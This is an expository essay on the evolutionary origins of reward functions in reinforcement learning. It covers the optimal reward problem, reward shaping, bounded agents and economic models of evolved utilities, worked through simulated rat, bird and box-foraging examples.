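# Evolutionary origins and transfer of reward functions in reinforcement learning

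## Reward, fitness and the question of where rewards come from

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. The learner receives a reward after each action and, over time, shifts its behaviour towards whatever increases the total. The term refers both to a branch of machine learning, used to train game players and robots, and to a family of ideas about how animals learn, from which that branch took much of its vocabulary. In both cases, there has to be a rule that turns what happens into numbers, which researchers call the reward function. An engineer who wants a robot to collect empty drinks cans can write this function by hand, giving a reward of one for each can, but nobody wrote a reward function for rats.

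One answer is that rewards evolved by natural selection. Animals whose rewards led them to learn useful things left more descendants, who inherited those rewards. If that is right, a computer search might find rewards for machines in the same way, by trying many reward functions and keeping the ones whose learners perform best.

### How a reinforcement learner works

A rat has just moved into a barn with grain in one corner. The rat is the agent, which learns and makes decisions, and the barn is its environment, though both statements will need correcting shortly. At each time step, the agent observes a state, here the rat's position in the barn, and chooses an action, here a move. It then receives a reward and observes a new state. In this example, the reward is 1 when the rat eats and 0 at every other step. The formal version of this exchange is the subject of the textbook chapter *Finite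 Markov Decision Processes*. In such a process, the probability of each next state and reward depends only on the present state and action. The agent's policy is a rule that specifies, for every state, which action to take or the probability of taking each action.

A rat that cared only about the very next reward would never cross an empty floor. What a reinforcement learner tries to increase is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, usually with later ones counting for less:

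G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a meal on the next move counts in full, and a meal on the fourth move from now counts 0.9³, or about 0.73. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. If each run ends with the meal, the last four places before the grain have values of about 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and a rat that always steps to the place with the higher value walks straight to the corner.

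The rat does not start out with those numbers. One common way of learning them is Q-learning, an algorithm that stores a value Q for each action in each state and corrects it after every step:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × the highest Q in the next state]

Here r is the reward just received, and the learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Suppose every Q starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The first time the rat finds the grain, only the value of its final move rises, to 0.5. On the second run, the value of the move before it also rises, to 0.225. That earlier move earns no reward itself, but it gains value because it leads to a place where a good move is available. Over repeated runs, value spreads backwards from the grain towards the door. The rat also needs to make a random move occasionally, or it may settle for the first spilled handful and never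 find the full sack behind the tractor. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used this kind of learner for their simulated animals.

A place or an event can attract the rat for two different reasons. Eating attracts it because eating gives a reward of 1, and did so before the rat had learned anything. This is primary reward. The barn door attracts it because the rat has learned to associate the door with the grain. This is learned value. Long before anyone programmed it, psychologists described how a neutral stimulus that regularly comes before a primary reward becomes rewarding in itself. They call such a stimulus a secondary reinforcer. It loses its attraction if the primary reward stops following it, so if the grain sack stays empty, the door will eventually stop attracting the rat.

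Learning, then, can explain why the door is attractive given that grain is, but not why grain is attractive in the first place. The mathematics of reinforcement learning takes the reward function as part of the problem statement. The computer scientist Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, counts this as a strength, because the theory could develop before anyone had settled how brains or machines generate rewards. However, it also means that the theory does not explain where the reward function came from.

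### The reward comes from inside the animal

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning shows reward passing from the environment to the agent. This is harmless for a chess program but misleading for an animal. A rat in a barn finds grain there, but its own nervous system produces the reward value. Barto borrows a distinction from the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz between rewards, which are the objects or events that bring an animal back for more, and reward signals, which are produced by reward neurons in the brain. Reinforcement learning researchers use "reward" to mean the signal.

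A rewarding object and the reward signal are easy to separate. The same grain produces a different signal in a hungry rat than in a full one. Animals with no unmet needs will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain, which produces the signal without any object.

The solution is to define the agent more narrowly, as the part of the animal that does the reward-based learning. Everything else, including the rest of the animal, counts as its environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the general rule that whatever the agent cannot change at will lies outside it. By this rule, a rat's muscles and eyes are outside the agent, and so is the machinery in its head that computes the reward. The boundary depends on the agent's control, not its knowledge, so an agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still be unable to set it. If the agent could set its own reward, the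 rat could reward itself continually without seeking grain.

Once the body counts as part of the environment, a rat's hunger becomes part of the state, along with its position. In a 1971 experiment by Mollenauer, which Barto retells, rats learned to run down an alley for food, some while hungry and some while fed, and the hungry ones ran faster. Another group was trained hungry and then tested fed. Those rats slowed down at once, so their internal state acted on their behaviour directly. A learner that stored a single value for each place in the alley would have slowed down only after eating the food on a full stomach and finding it worth less.

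### Drives, puzzles and curiosity

Psychologists were debating where rewards come from well before there were programs to reward. Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, developed in the 1940s and early 1950s, was among the most influential answers. In Hull's account, the body has needs for food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. An unmet need creates a drive, and whatever reduces the drive is rewarding. Anything else an animal works for has become rewarding by association. For example, a hungry animal may value a door because it leads to grain. People who build robots still use the idea, for instance by monitoring a robot's battery and rewarding the robot for bringing the charge back into range.

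Hull's theory allows for no other source of reward, so animals that worked for things they had no bodily need of were evidence against it. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles without food or water as a reward, and he and his colleagues showed that they learned to undo the latches without error. Other monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Hungry rats would, under certain conditions, explore unfamiliar ground rather than eat, and rats crossed a painful electrified grid to reach somewhere new.

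Hull's followers could reply that exploring has become a secondary reinforcer because it has led to food in the past. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues give two reasons why most psychologists did not accept this explanation. Children explore very soon after birth, before exploration could have been paired with food or comfort often enough to become a secondary reinforcer. Secondary reinforcers also lose their effect unless the primary reward keeps following them, whereas the chance to explore stays rewarding without it. Daniel Berlyne, who studied curiosity for decades, likewise found exploration less and less likely to derive from hunger, thirst or fear as evidence grew of how early it appears. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in the motives behind exploration.

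This argument by elimination is good evidence against one particular learned origin, but it does not by itself show how selection produced the motive, or even that the inherited thing is a reward. The window experiment counts against the possibility that monkeys simply inherit a habit of fiddling with latches, because an inborn habit of looking through windows would not teach a monkey to press a bar. For the view through the window to reinforce the pressing, it has to work in the learning process the way food does.

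The quickest fix was to add drives for manipulation, exploration, activity and so on to Hull's list. Robert White objected in 1959 that these were not drives in Hull's sense. A bored monkey has no tissue deficit, no act of consumption ends its urge to explore, and exploring animals often seek more stimulation. White instead proposed a general motive to deal effectively with one's surroundings. Berlyne proposed that novelty, surprise and complexity make things interesting, and that they attract most strongly at moderate levels, between boredom and confusion.

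In 1957, Dember, Earl and Paradise put rats one at a time in a runway shaped like a figure eight. One loop had horizontal stripes on its walls, which look much the same to a rat running past them, and the other had vertical stripes, which flicker by. Rats that first preferred the horizontal loop later spent most of their time in the vertical one, while rats that first preferred the vertical loop rarely switched. When the experimenters paired horizontal stripes with plain walls, which are simpler, the rats moved towards the stripes, so the direction of the stripes could not explain the result. The experimenters proposed that a sight becomes simpler as an animal gets used to it, so the animal moves on to something slightly more complex. If they are right, the reward for looking at a wall depends on what the rat already knows about walls, and memory is an input to the reward function, as hunger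 is.

This work produced the distinction between intrinsic motivation, doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, and extrinsic motivation, doing it for a specific outcome such as food or a prize. Machine-learning researchers adopted the terms but changed their meanings. They usually call a reward extrinsic if it defines the task, such as the points in a game, and intrinsic if it produces something like curiosity or play in the program. In the classic example, Jürgen Schmidhuber's early proposals from the 1990s, the program earns reward when its predictions improve, so it seeks out things it can still learn. Some papers use "intrinsic" more broadly for whatever reward the agent learns from, including food, to distinguish it from the score researchers use to judge the agent. "Internal reward" is a less confusing name for that reward.

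Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that all reward signals come from inside the animal, so this cannot be what makes some rewards intrinsic. Most signals also depend on the outside. A food signal depends on the food and on satiety, and a curiosity signal depends on the event and on the animal's ability to predict it. The evidence on exploration also shows that intrinsic rewards are primary rather than learned. Barto proposes that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ in degree, according to how directly and reliably the rewarded behaviour leads to leaving descendants. Eating has a short and reliable connection, while play has a long and uncertain one, through skills that may or may not be useful later. On this view curiosity and hunger are both primary rewards with the same origin, so the puzzle about Harlow's monkeys becomes a question about evolution.

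### Fitness, and learning inside selection

Fitness measures the success of a whole lifetime, and it differs from the reward the rat learns from. In nature, fitness is the number of offspring. In a computer experiment, researchers can compute it however they choose from an agent's complete history, and Barto, Singh and Lewis used the amount of food eaten as a stand-in for reproductive success. The rat never receives its fitness as a signal. It receives rewards step by step, and it can collect many of them without leaving any offspring. An internal reward given for exactly what fitness counts, and nothing else, is a fitness-based reward. Whether this is the best reward for a learner is not obvious and has to be settled by theory and experiment.

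The process has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the rat learns within a single life. It acts, receives rewards and adjusts its values until it knows the way to the grain. The outer loop runs across many lives. In a computer, researchers pick a candidate reward function, give it to a fresh agent in an environment drawn from some set, let the agent learn for a lifetime, and score its whole history by the fitness measure. They repeat this over many environments, average the scores, and go on to the next candidate. Singh, Lewis and Barto call the candidate with the highest expected fitness the optimal reward function. In nature, no one scores the candidates. Rats with different inherited rewards are born, learn, and breed or fail to breed, and the mixture of rewards in the population changes. The comparison with a deliberate search is an analogy, and some experiments follow the biology much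 more closely than others.

The outer loop passes on the reward function, but the values a rat learns die with it. Barto points out that the two loops can therefore pick up different kinds of things. If food has had the same smell for thousands of generations, selection can make that smell a primary reward. It cannot do the same for the north-east corner of a barn unless food has lain in that corner for many generations, so each rat has to learn that food is there. An inherited reward for the smell is useful in every barn because the smell is the same in all of them.

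This theory leaves three questions open. The first is whether selection explains the rewards that animals have, curiosity as well as hunger, and whether an artificial search over rewards would find similar ones. The second is whether a reward that selection favoured in one set of worlds still works in a new environment, body or learning algorithm, where a smell that used to lead to food may no longer do so. The third is why animals inherit rewards at all, since selection can also build behaviour directly, as it did with the reflex that pulls a paw away from something painful. A rat born with only a liking for grain has to learn the way to it and can starve while learning, a risk that a rat born knowing the way would avoid.

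## The theoretical case for rewarding things other than reproduction

Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, yet animals have inherited rewards for food, warmth, sex and novelty rather than a single reward for reproducing. Computer scientists and economists have both worked out conditions under which this arrangement is better, and they agree that the main one is a limit on what the animal knows or can work out.

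### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues pose the choice of a reward as an optimisation problem. Take a particular agent A, with its senses, memory and learning algorithm fixed. Let R be the set of reward functions that this agent can represent, P a probability distribution over the environments it may face, and F the fitness measure. The optimal reward function is then

r* = arg max_{r ∈ R} E_{M∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r),M⟩} [F(h)]

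M is an environment drawn from P, and h is one life that agent A might live there while learning from the reward r. The inner E averages fitness over the agent's possible lives in an environment, the outer E averages over environments, and "arg max" selects the reward function with the highest average fitness. For rats, M could be a barn, h could be everything that happens to one rat in it, and F(h) could be the number of pups that rat has.

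R includes the fitness-based reward, which for rats gives 1 at each birth and 0 at every other moment. (A reward for staying alive, which some simulated populations use, would come close to it.) The optimal reward is by definition the best member of R, so it can never do worse than the fitness-based reward, for any agent and any set of environments. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) points out that this holds only if the search includes the fitness-based reward.

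The guarantee holds only on average, so the optimal reward may do worse than the fitness-based one in a particular barn. It also allows the two to tie. If rats that cared only about births always did as well as any others, the definition would still hold, and a liking for grain would not help them. Showing that some other reward does strictly better requires a premise about the agent.

### Why limits matter

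Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ask when an engineer should give an artificial agent a goal that differs from the engineer's own. The engineer's goal takes the place of fitness here. They answer that a different goal helps when the agent is bounded, meaning that its planning, senses, memory or learning falls short of what the task demands.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no such limits would find the behaviour with the highest fitness from the fitness-based reward alone, so no other reward could improve on it. This is close to true by definition if "no limits" means that the agent can follow any rule for turning past experience into action. They also conjecture that, in many environments and for many kinds of limit, a bounded agent with a well-chosen reward does strictly better than the best bounded agent with the fitness-based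 reward. The case for rewarding things other than reproduction depends on this second conjecture, which cannot be true of every bounded agent, because an agent that moves at random whatever its reward gains nothing from a better one.

A short corridor shows where the advantage comes from. Its cells are numbered 0 to 5, with food in cell 5. A rat starts in cell 0, against the end wall, so its first step has to be to the right. After each meal the rat goes back to cell 0 and new food appears. Fitness is the number of meals. The rat can plan two steps ahead. If one two-step plan yields more reward than the others, the rat follows it. If all plans yield the same reward, it steps left or right at random.

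Suppose first that only food gives reward. From cells 0, 1 and 2, no two-step plan reaches the food, so the rat wanders. Write T₀, T₁ and T₂ for the average number of steps it needs to get from each of these cells to cell 3:

T₀ = 1 + T₁

T₁ = 1 + (T₀ + T₂)/2

T₂ = 1 + T₁/2

The solution is T₀ = 9, T₁ = 8 and T₂ = 5. From cell 3, the food is within range and takes 2 more steps, which makes 11 steps per meal.

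A second reward function also adds 0.1 for every step towards the food and subtracts 0.1 for every step away. Even in cell 0, two steps to the right now give a reward of 0.2 and any other plan gives less, so the rat walks straight to the food in 5 steps. In 110 steps it eats 22 meals, compared with about 10 when only food gives reward. A rat that could plan five steps ahead would find the food from cell 0 and eat 22 meals with either reward function, so the extra reward helps only a rat that can't plan that far.

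Sorg and colleagues found the same pattern in a somewhat larger world, a grid of nine cells with three dead-end corridors. A simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one corridor, and each time it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the others. The bird can see the worm but can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, which the researchers varied from 0 to 9. Its internal reward combines a reward for eating with a bonus for actions it has not taken recently in its current situation. The researchers searched for the best mixture at each planning depth. At depth 0 the bird moved at random, so the bonus made no difference. At depth 8 or more it could always plan its way to the worm, and no mixture did better than the reward for eating alone. At depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two or more extra steps. The researchers expect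 the benefit to rise and fall in the same way with other kinds of limit, but they have not proved this.

### Shaping, and where it stops working

The graded reward in the corridor belongs to a family that engineers have used for decades to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such extra rewards are safe. Give every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add to its ordinary reward the bonus that the lecture notes *Inverse RL* write as

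F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here F stands for the bonus, not for fitness, a is the action and γ is the discount rate. In the corridor, γ is 1 and each cell's potential is 0.1 times the cell's number, so a step to the right adds 0.1 to the score and a step to the left subtracts 0.1. According to the theorem, a bonus of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the potential.

The reason is that the bonuses cancel. The first is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted by γ because it comes a step later, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). Adding them removes Φ(s₁), the third bonus removes Φ(s₂), and so on. With γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the bonuses over an endless run sum to −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and cannot change which policy is best. If each meal in the corridor ends a run, every route from cell 0 to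 the food collects the same total bonus, 0.5, so a detour earns nothing extra.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows the converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best unless more is known about the environment. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, recounted by Sorg, a simulated bicycle received a small bonus for travelling towards its goal but no penalty for travelling away, and it rode in circles. The corridor has the same problem if there is no penalty for stepping away from the food. Walking straight to the food then earns 1.5 (1 for the meal and 0.5 in bonuses) and ends the run, but each step back and forth along the way adds another 0.1, so a rat that doesn't discount future rewards could always earn more by delaying the meal.

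Shaping therefore helps a bounded agent without giving it a new aim. That is enough in the corridor, because the rat can follow the best policy once something points it in the right direction. But when an agent's limits prevent it from following the best policy, a guarantee that shaping preserves that policy is of little use. In a foraging experiment by Singh and colleagues, for example, the agent could neither see the food nor remember where it had already looked. The best reward kept it exploring throughout its life, which they argue no shaping reward could do.

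The effect of shaping can also fade. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with suitably chosen Q-values, and experience can overwrite those initial values. If playing with empty boxes becomes useful only in the second half of life, as in one of the worlds Singh and colleagues built, the effect of a shaping reward for playing may have faded by the time food arrives.

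Sorg gives an example in which the best reward contradicts the fitness measure. His agent, a Q-learner, lives on a six-by-six grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. Eating a worm adds 0.04 to its fitness and eating a fish adds 1, but to catch a fish it has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn this. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lifetimes between 1,000 and 50,000 steps. For lifetimes from about 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward made worms pleasant and fish very unpleasant, because an agent that learned to fish would die before it caught enough fish to make up for the time spent learning. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best reward made fish pleasant and worms so unpleasant that the agent stopped eating them.

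Agents whose rewards kept the true ranking of fish and worms took up fishing only when they lived about 40,000 steps. When Sorg made the agent move at random more often, fishing became harder to learn and the switch to fishing came at longer lifetimes. The best reward depended on how long the agent lived and how often it moved at random, as well as on what the food was worth.

This experiment does not show that shaping would have failed, because Sorg compared the best reward with the fitness-based reward plus a constant, not with every possible potential. A potential equal to the true long-run value of each state would have sent the agent fishing almost from birth, but whoever supplied it would already need to know how to fish. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Sorg shows that for some planning agents even the best shaping reward performs worse than the best reward overall.

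### The same result in economics

Economists reached a parallel conclusion with a different kind of agent. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people want food and sex for their own sake when only descendants matter for evolutionary success. Their agent makes a single decision instead of learning by trial and error. It decides based on its beliefs and its utilities, the economists' term for how much it wants each thing, which are set by natural selection. Sorg names the paper as an influence, so the two fields did not reach their conclusions entirely independently, but the paper's derivation does not use reinforcement learning.

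The decision might be whether to eat something that is risky to get. If the agent eats, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it declines, with probability q. It knows neither number. It receives a noisy signal about each and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. This assumption stands in for the fact that no brain comes with a separate, correct method of judgement for every kind of situation. Surviving to reproduce is worth 1 to the agent, and the act of eating is worth an additional y. Let Δ be the true advantage of eating, p − q, and let δ be the advantage as the agent estimates it. The agent eats whenever y + δ is greater than zero. The y that gives it the best chance of reproducing satisfies

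E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The agent is undecided exactly when δ equals −y. The condition requires that eating and declining be equally good on average in those cases. If eating were better, a slightly larger y would help, and if it were worse, a slightly smaller y would. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the average true advantage never falls as the estimated advantage rises. When an agent reads its signals correctly, an estimated advantage of zero means an expected true advantage of zero, so the best y is 0. Such an agent needs only the wish for descendants, and it eats because it understands that eating helps. An agent that misreads its signals almost always does better with some other y.

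In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The other probability, q, is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is pure noise, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The agent takes both signals at face value. Since the noise averages 1/2, declining tends to look better than it is, and the agent turns down too many good meals. The best liking for food is y = 1/3. Working through the probabilities gives a success rate of 50 per cent for an agent with no liking for food, about 52.5 per cent for one with the best liking, and about 55.6 per cent for one that knew q. The best liking therefore recovers a little under half of the success lost to bad information.

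How much an agent should like an action depends on the mistakes it makes in close calls, because a small change in the liking alters no other decision. The liking therefore need not match how useful the action is, or even how badly the agent underrates it on average. An agent that enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate taste for courtship, however useful courtship may be. Samuelson and Swinkels construct a case in which the agent is right on average about both options and still does better with a slight dislike of one of them. When the agent's beliefs carry almost no information, the best utility determines the choice almost regardless of them. They illustrate this with blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds.

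In the model, selection cannot avoid all this by improving the agent's judgement, because no single rule for reading signals removes the need for y across many different situations. In the example above, any given rule makes y = 0 the right choice for only one value of q. Outside the model, Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can change tastes far more easily than knowledge. Some animals like carrots slightly more than other animals do, and selection can work on that difference directly. Evolving inborn knowledge of vitamin A and everything it does in the body would take vastly more trial and error. Larger brains also use more energy, and larger heads make childbirth more dangerous.

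Utilities that correct for poor information can look irrational. For example, an agent's liking for steak affects both whether it goes hunting and whether it eats a steak that is already there. The agent may have good recent information about whether to hunt, but its belief that food will stay plentiful is a poor guide to whether to eat, because famine can follow many good years. A strong liking for steak sends the agent on dangerous hunts, and a weak one lets it pass up meals. A moderate liking combined with a penalty for leaving visible food uneaten works better than either. In one worked case, eating adds 1/8 to utility and declining a visible meal subtracts 1/4, so the total incentive to eat is 3/8 when the food is present and 1/8 when it is not. The sight of an uneaten steak has no direct effect on anyone's descendants, but it enters the utility function because it marks a situation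 in which the agent's beliefs are less reliable.

Samuelson and Swinkels explain the fear of snakes in a similar way. Suppose a snake-infested swamp kills one visitor in 1,000 and gives the other 999 no sign of danger, while a poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the rest ill. People who wrongly think the mushroom is safe will almost certainly find out at the first meal and stop, but people who make the same mistake about the swamp will keep crossing it, and have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 crossings. A fear that ignores reassurance is therefore more useful for snakes than for mushrooms, even though eating one mushroom is twice as likely to be fatal as crossing the swamp once. The limit in this case is on learning, because people get no warning of their mistake before it kills them.

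Learning is also central to an earlier model by Arthur Robson, published in 2001 and summarised by Samuelson and Swinkels. Robson's agents have to learn from experience, for example, which foods are most useful where they live. An agent that judged foods by the number of its descendants would have far too small a sample, since even a prolific parent has far fewer children than meals. Wanting particular nutrients makes learning easier. The rat in the corridor had a similar problem, because a reward that came only with food gave it no feedback for most of the way.

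Later work extends the approach to utilities that change over a lifetime. Psychologists report that people choose as if things will bring more satisfaction than they do. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, argue that this gap may be useful. If what people enjoy depends on what they have already had, foreseeing that adjustment can distort their choices. The distortion is smaller when the utility that drives a choice differs from the utility experienced afterward.

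### Does selection optimise, and does it explain agents?

Natural selection works mostly with small changes to existing traits, so it can get stuck on a reward that no small change improves, even if a better one exists. This isn't a serious problem for the argument, which doesn't require animals to have optimal rewards.

Singh and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't require reaching the true optimum, only that some rewards give their bearers an advantage over others. A very small change in reward can also be enough to start producing an advantage. In the corridor, a reward of 0.001 for each step towards the food would do instead of 0.1, because the rat wanders only when all its plans look equally good, and the slightest difference lets it choose between them. A tiny mutation would therefore take it from about 10 meals to 22. In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, the assumption about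 estimated and true advantages gives fitness a single peak, so a series of small changes in how much the agent likes steak leads to the best value.

Engineers have also improved rewards in small steps. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a method that gradually adjusts the reward during the agent's lifetime, with formal guarantees of convergence. Unlike mutation, their method calculates which direction to step in.

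Other cases may not be as smooth as the corridor. In Sorg's fishing world, the best reward for a medium-length life and the best reward for a long one give each of the two foods opposite signs. If lifetimes grew longer, a lineage would have to reverse both signs, and reversing only one might leave its members worse off than before. The replies show that selection can favour rewards for things other than reproduction, but not that it always finds the best ones.

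Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, take the doubt about optimisation further. Following the economist Herbert Simon, they hold that organisms generally "satisfice", or do well enough, rather than maximise anything. On their account, evolution applies a minimal criterion, survival to reproductive age, which many different solutions meet. If they are right, an animal's finding something rewarding is weak evidence that this was the best reward available. That reward may have worked better than the alternatives, or it may simply not have been fatal. The same doubt applies to Samuelson and Swinkels' explanation of the fear of snakes, because their model shows that such a fear would be useful, but not that it spread for that reason.

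Hamidi and Deacon's main objection is that selection does not explain what makes something an agent, though they grant that it offers an account of where an animal's rewards come from. Selection can operate only on things that already maintain and copy themselves, and evolutionary theory takes those processes for granted. A living thing must keep taking in matter and energy, or it will reach chemical equilibrium and die. Hamidi and Deacon look for the basis of agency in the thermodynamics of staying alive, and they argue that an account of reward must have the same basis. They present this as a necessary first step and do not expect it to explain human agency by itself.

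They are right that the optimal reward problem offers no explanation of why there are agents at all, since the agent A is one of its inputs. We can still use it to compare rewards for an agent that already exists. That comparison is valid whatever makes the rat an agent, because the rat still eats more with one reward than with the other.

The theory takes the agent as given, but selection shapes foresight as well as rewards. The graded reward helps only because the rat's foresight is short, and a lineage that evolved to plan five steps ahead would not need it. To explain why rewards changed while planning stayed short, the theory has to rely on Samuelson and Swinkels' argument that tastes are easier to alter than brains.

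## Searching for the best reward in small simulated worlds

In a small enough world, a computer can search for the optimal reward by testing every candidate on a list. Singh and colleagues did this for simulated animals that eat from boxes. The best reward they found favoured opening a box as well as eating.

### Two boxes

The animal lives on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. Two of the four corners hold boxes. Their locations vary between lifetimes but not within one, so there are six possible layouts. At each step the animal can move in one of four directions, open a box or eat. A closed box contains food. When the animal opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the animal must eat then, because the food escapes when the box opens fully. An open box has a 1 in 10 chance of closing at each step, and closing refills it with food. Fitness is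 the number of meals in a lifetime.

The animal is a Q-learner like the rat in the barn, with a discount rate of 0.99 and initial estimates within 0.001 of zero. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigns numbers between −1 and 1 to the possible combinations of hunger and box status. They scored each function using the learning rate and level of random exploration that worked best for it, so that no function scored poorly just because the learner was badly tuned.

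In one version of the experiment, closed boxes contain food throughout the animal's life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the animal lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000, so it cannot eat during that time. The table compares the winning rewards with the best fitness-based ones, which here can assign one value to having just eaten and another to being hungry.

| State | Food always: best reward | Food always: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best reward | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
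|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
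| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

When food is always available, the best reward gives a hungry animal 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. This reward helps because the animal rarely discovers a meal by accident. If it picks at random among its six actions beside a closed box, it has a 1 in 6 chance of opening the box, but only a 1 in 36 chance of opening it and then eating. With a reward only for meals, the animal would learn nothing about boxes until it happened to eat. The extra reward for opening them teaches it to go to the boxes sooner, which gives it many more chances to discover that it can eat there.

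When food appears only in the second half of an animal's life, the best reward for a half-open box is −0.01. This negative value is still an incentive because every other hungry state gives −0.05. Animals with this reward practised on empty boxes until food arrived at step 10,000, and then ate at a nearly constant rate from the start. Animals with the best fitness-based reward only began learning at that point that boxes lead to food.

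The winning rewards also give more for a meal when the other box is open. An animal that waits beside one box never opens the other, so in the first version each of its meals gives 0.3, while an animal that runs back and forth often gets 0.7. Running back and forth also produces more meals in most layouts, because the trip takes less time on average than waiting for a box to close. Animals given the fitness-based reward mostly stayed beside one box. Under some other rewards, animals kept both boxes open more of the time than under the winning reward, but they neglected to eat.

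The penalties for hunger encourage exploration because the learner's initial estimates are near zero. Suppose each hungry step gives −0.005 and the learning rate is 0.5. The first time the animal tries an action without success, its estimate for that action falls to about −0.0025. The estimates for untried actions are still near zero and now look better, so an animal that always picks the action with the highest estimate will work through all its options. If the reward for hunger is zero, a failure barely changes the estimate, and the animal depends much more on random moves to reach somewhere new.

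The size of this effect can be calculated exactly. A Q-learner that starts with estimates of zero makes the same choices as one that receives 0.005 more at every step and starts with estimates of 0.5, which is 0.005 divided by 1 − 0.99. A meal would then give 0.705, so the animal at first treats every untried action as nearly as good as a meal. Singh and colleagues think this optimism explains why rewards that give zero for hunger did so badly. If so, part of the winner's advantage over a plain reward for eating is unrelated to the boxes, and an engineer could get it by setting the initial estimates higher. The winner also beat the fitness-based reward that includes a penalty for hunger, which is the fairer comparison.

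### A worm the bird cannot see

The second experiment by Singh and colleagues uses the three-corridor grid in which Sorg and colleagues varied how far a bird could plan. The worm again moves to another corridor each time the bird eats, but this bird can see the worm only when standing on it. The bird lives for 10,000 steps.

The bird builds a model of this world by counting outcomes. If an action has led to an outcome in half of its trials, the bird estimates the chance of that outcome as one half. It assumes that an action it has never tried will change nothing. At every step it follows the best plan according to its model, and acts at random only when plans tie. It observes only its position, whether it is hungry and whether there is a worm in its cell, so its model has no record of which corridors it has just checked.

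Its reward is a weighted sum of two parts:

reward = β_F × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second part is zero if the bird repeats an action at once, half its weight after two steps, and nine-tenths after ten. The search put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on actions the bird had not taken recently. Birds with this reward ate 408.7 worms on average, while birds with the fitness-based reward ate 1.09.

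A bird with the fitness-based reward wanders at random until its first meal, because all plans look equally good. Its model then contains one corridor where it has found food, so the bird goes back, and finds nothing. If this is its second visit, its model now estimates the chance of food there at one half. After nine failures the estimate is one tenth, but it never reaches zero, and no other plan in the model leads to food. The bird therefore keeps returning to the one corridor where no worm can appear until the bird has eaten somewhere else.

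The best reward makes the corridor the bird has just visited less attractive than the ones it hasn't visited recently. This is enough to keep the bird searching all three, even though the reward doesn't correct the model.

The fitness-based reward's 1.09 worms is a poor baseline for the best reward, because almost anything would improve on a bird that never leaves an empty corridor. Random movement is a fairer baseline. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5 worms, and the best reward improved on that nearly sevenfold. The bird also moves at random when both weights are zero, so a reward function that gives no reward at all beats the fitness-based one by a factor of about 56. The best reward still fell far short of what was possible. Based on the number of steps between the ends of the corridors, a bird that remembered which ones it had checked since its last meal could eat every eight or nine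 steps, or about 1,150 times in its life.

Some of the gain may come from memory rather than from a better goal. To calculate c, the bird's reward mechanism has to store when the bird last took each action in each state, and the fitness-based bird could not use that record. Singh and colleagues did not test a bird that was rewarded only for worms but could use the record to plan.

### What the experimenters chose

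In both worlds, the best reward differed from fitness, for reasons that can be traced step by step. But the experimenters had made many of the important choices before the search began. They chose meals as the fitness measure and decided what the reward could depend on. They also set the chance of a box closing so that running between boxes would usually beat waiting at one. In the foraging world, they included a reward for neglected actions because they expected a bird rewarded only for eating to have too little guidance. The search then determined how much weight that reward should have.

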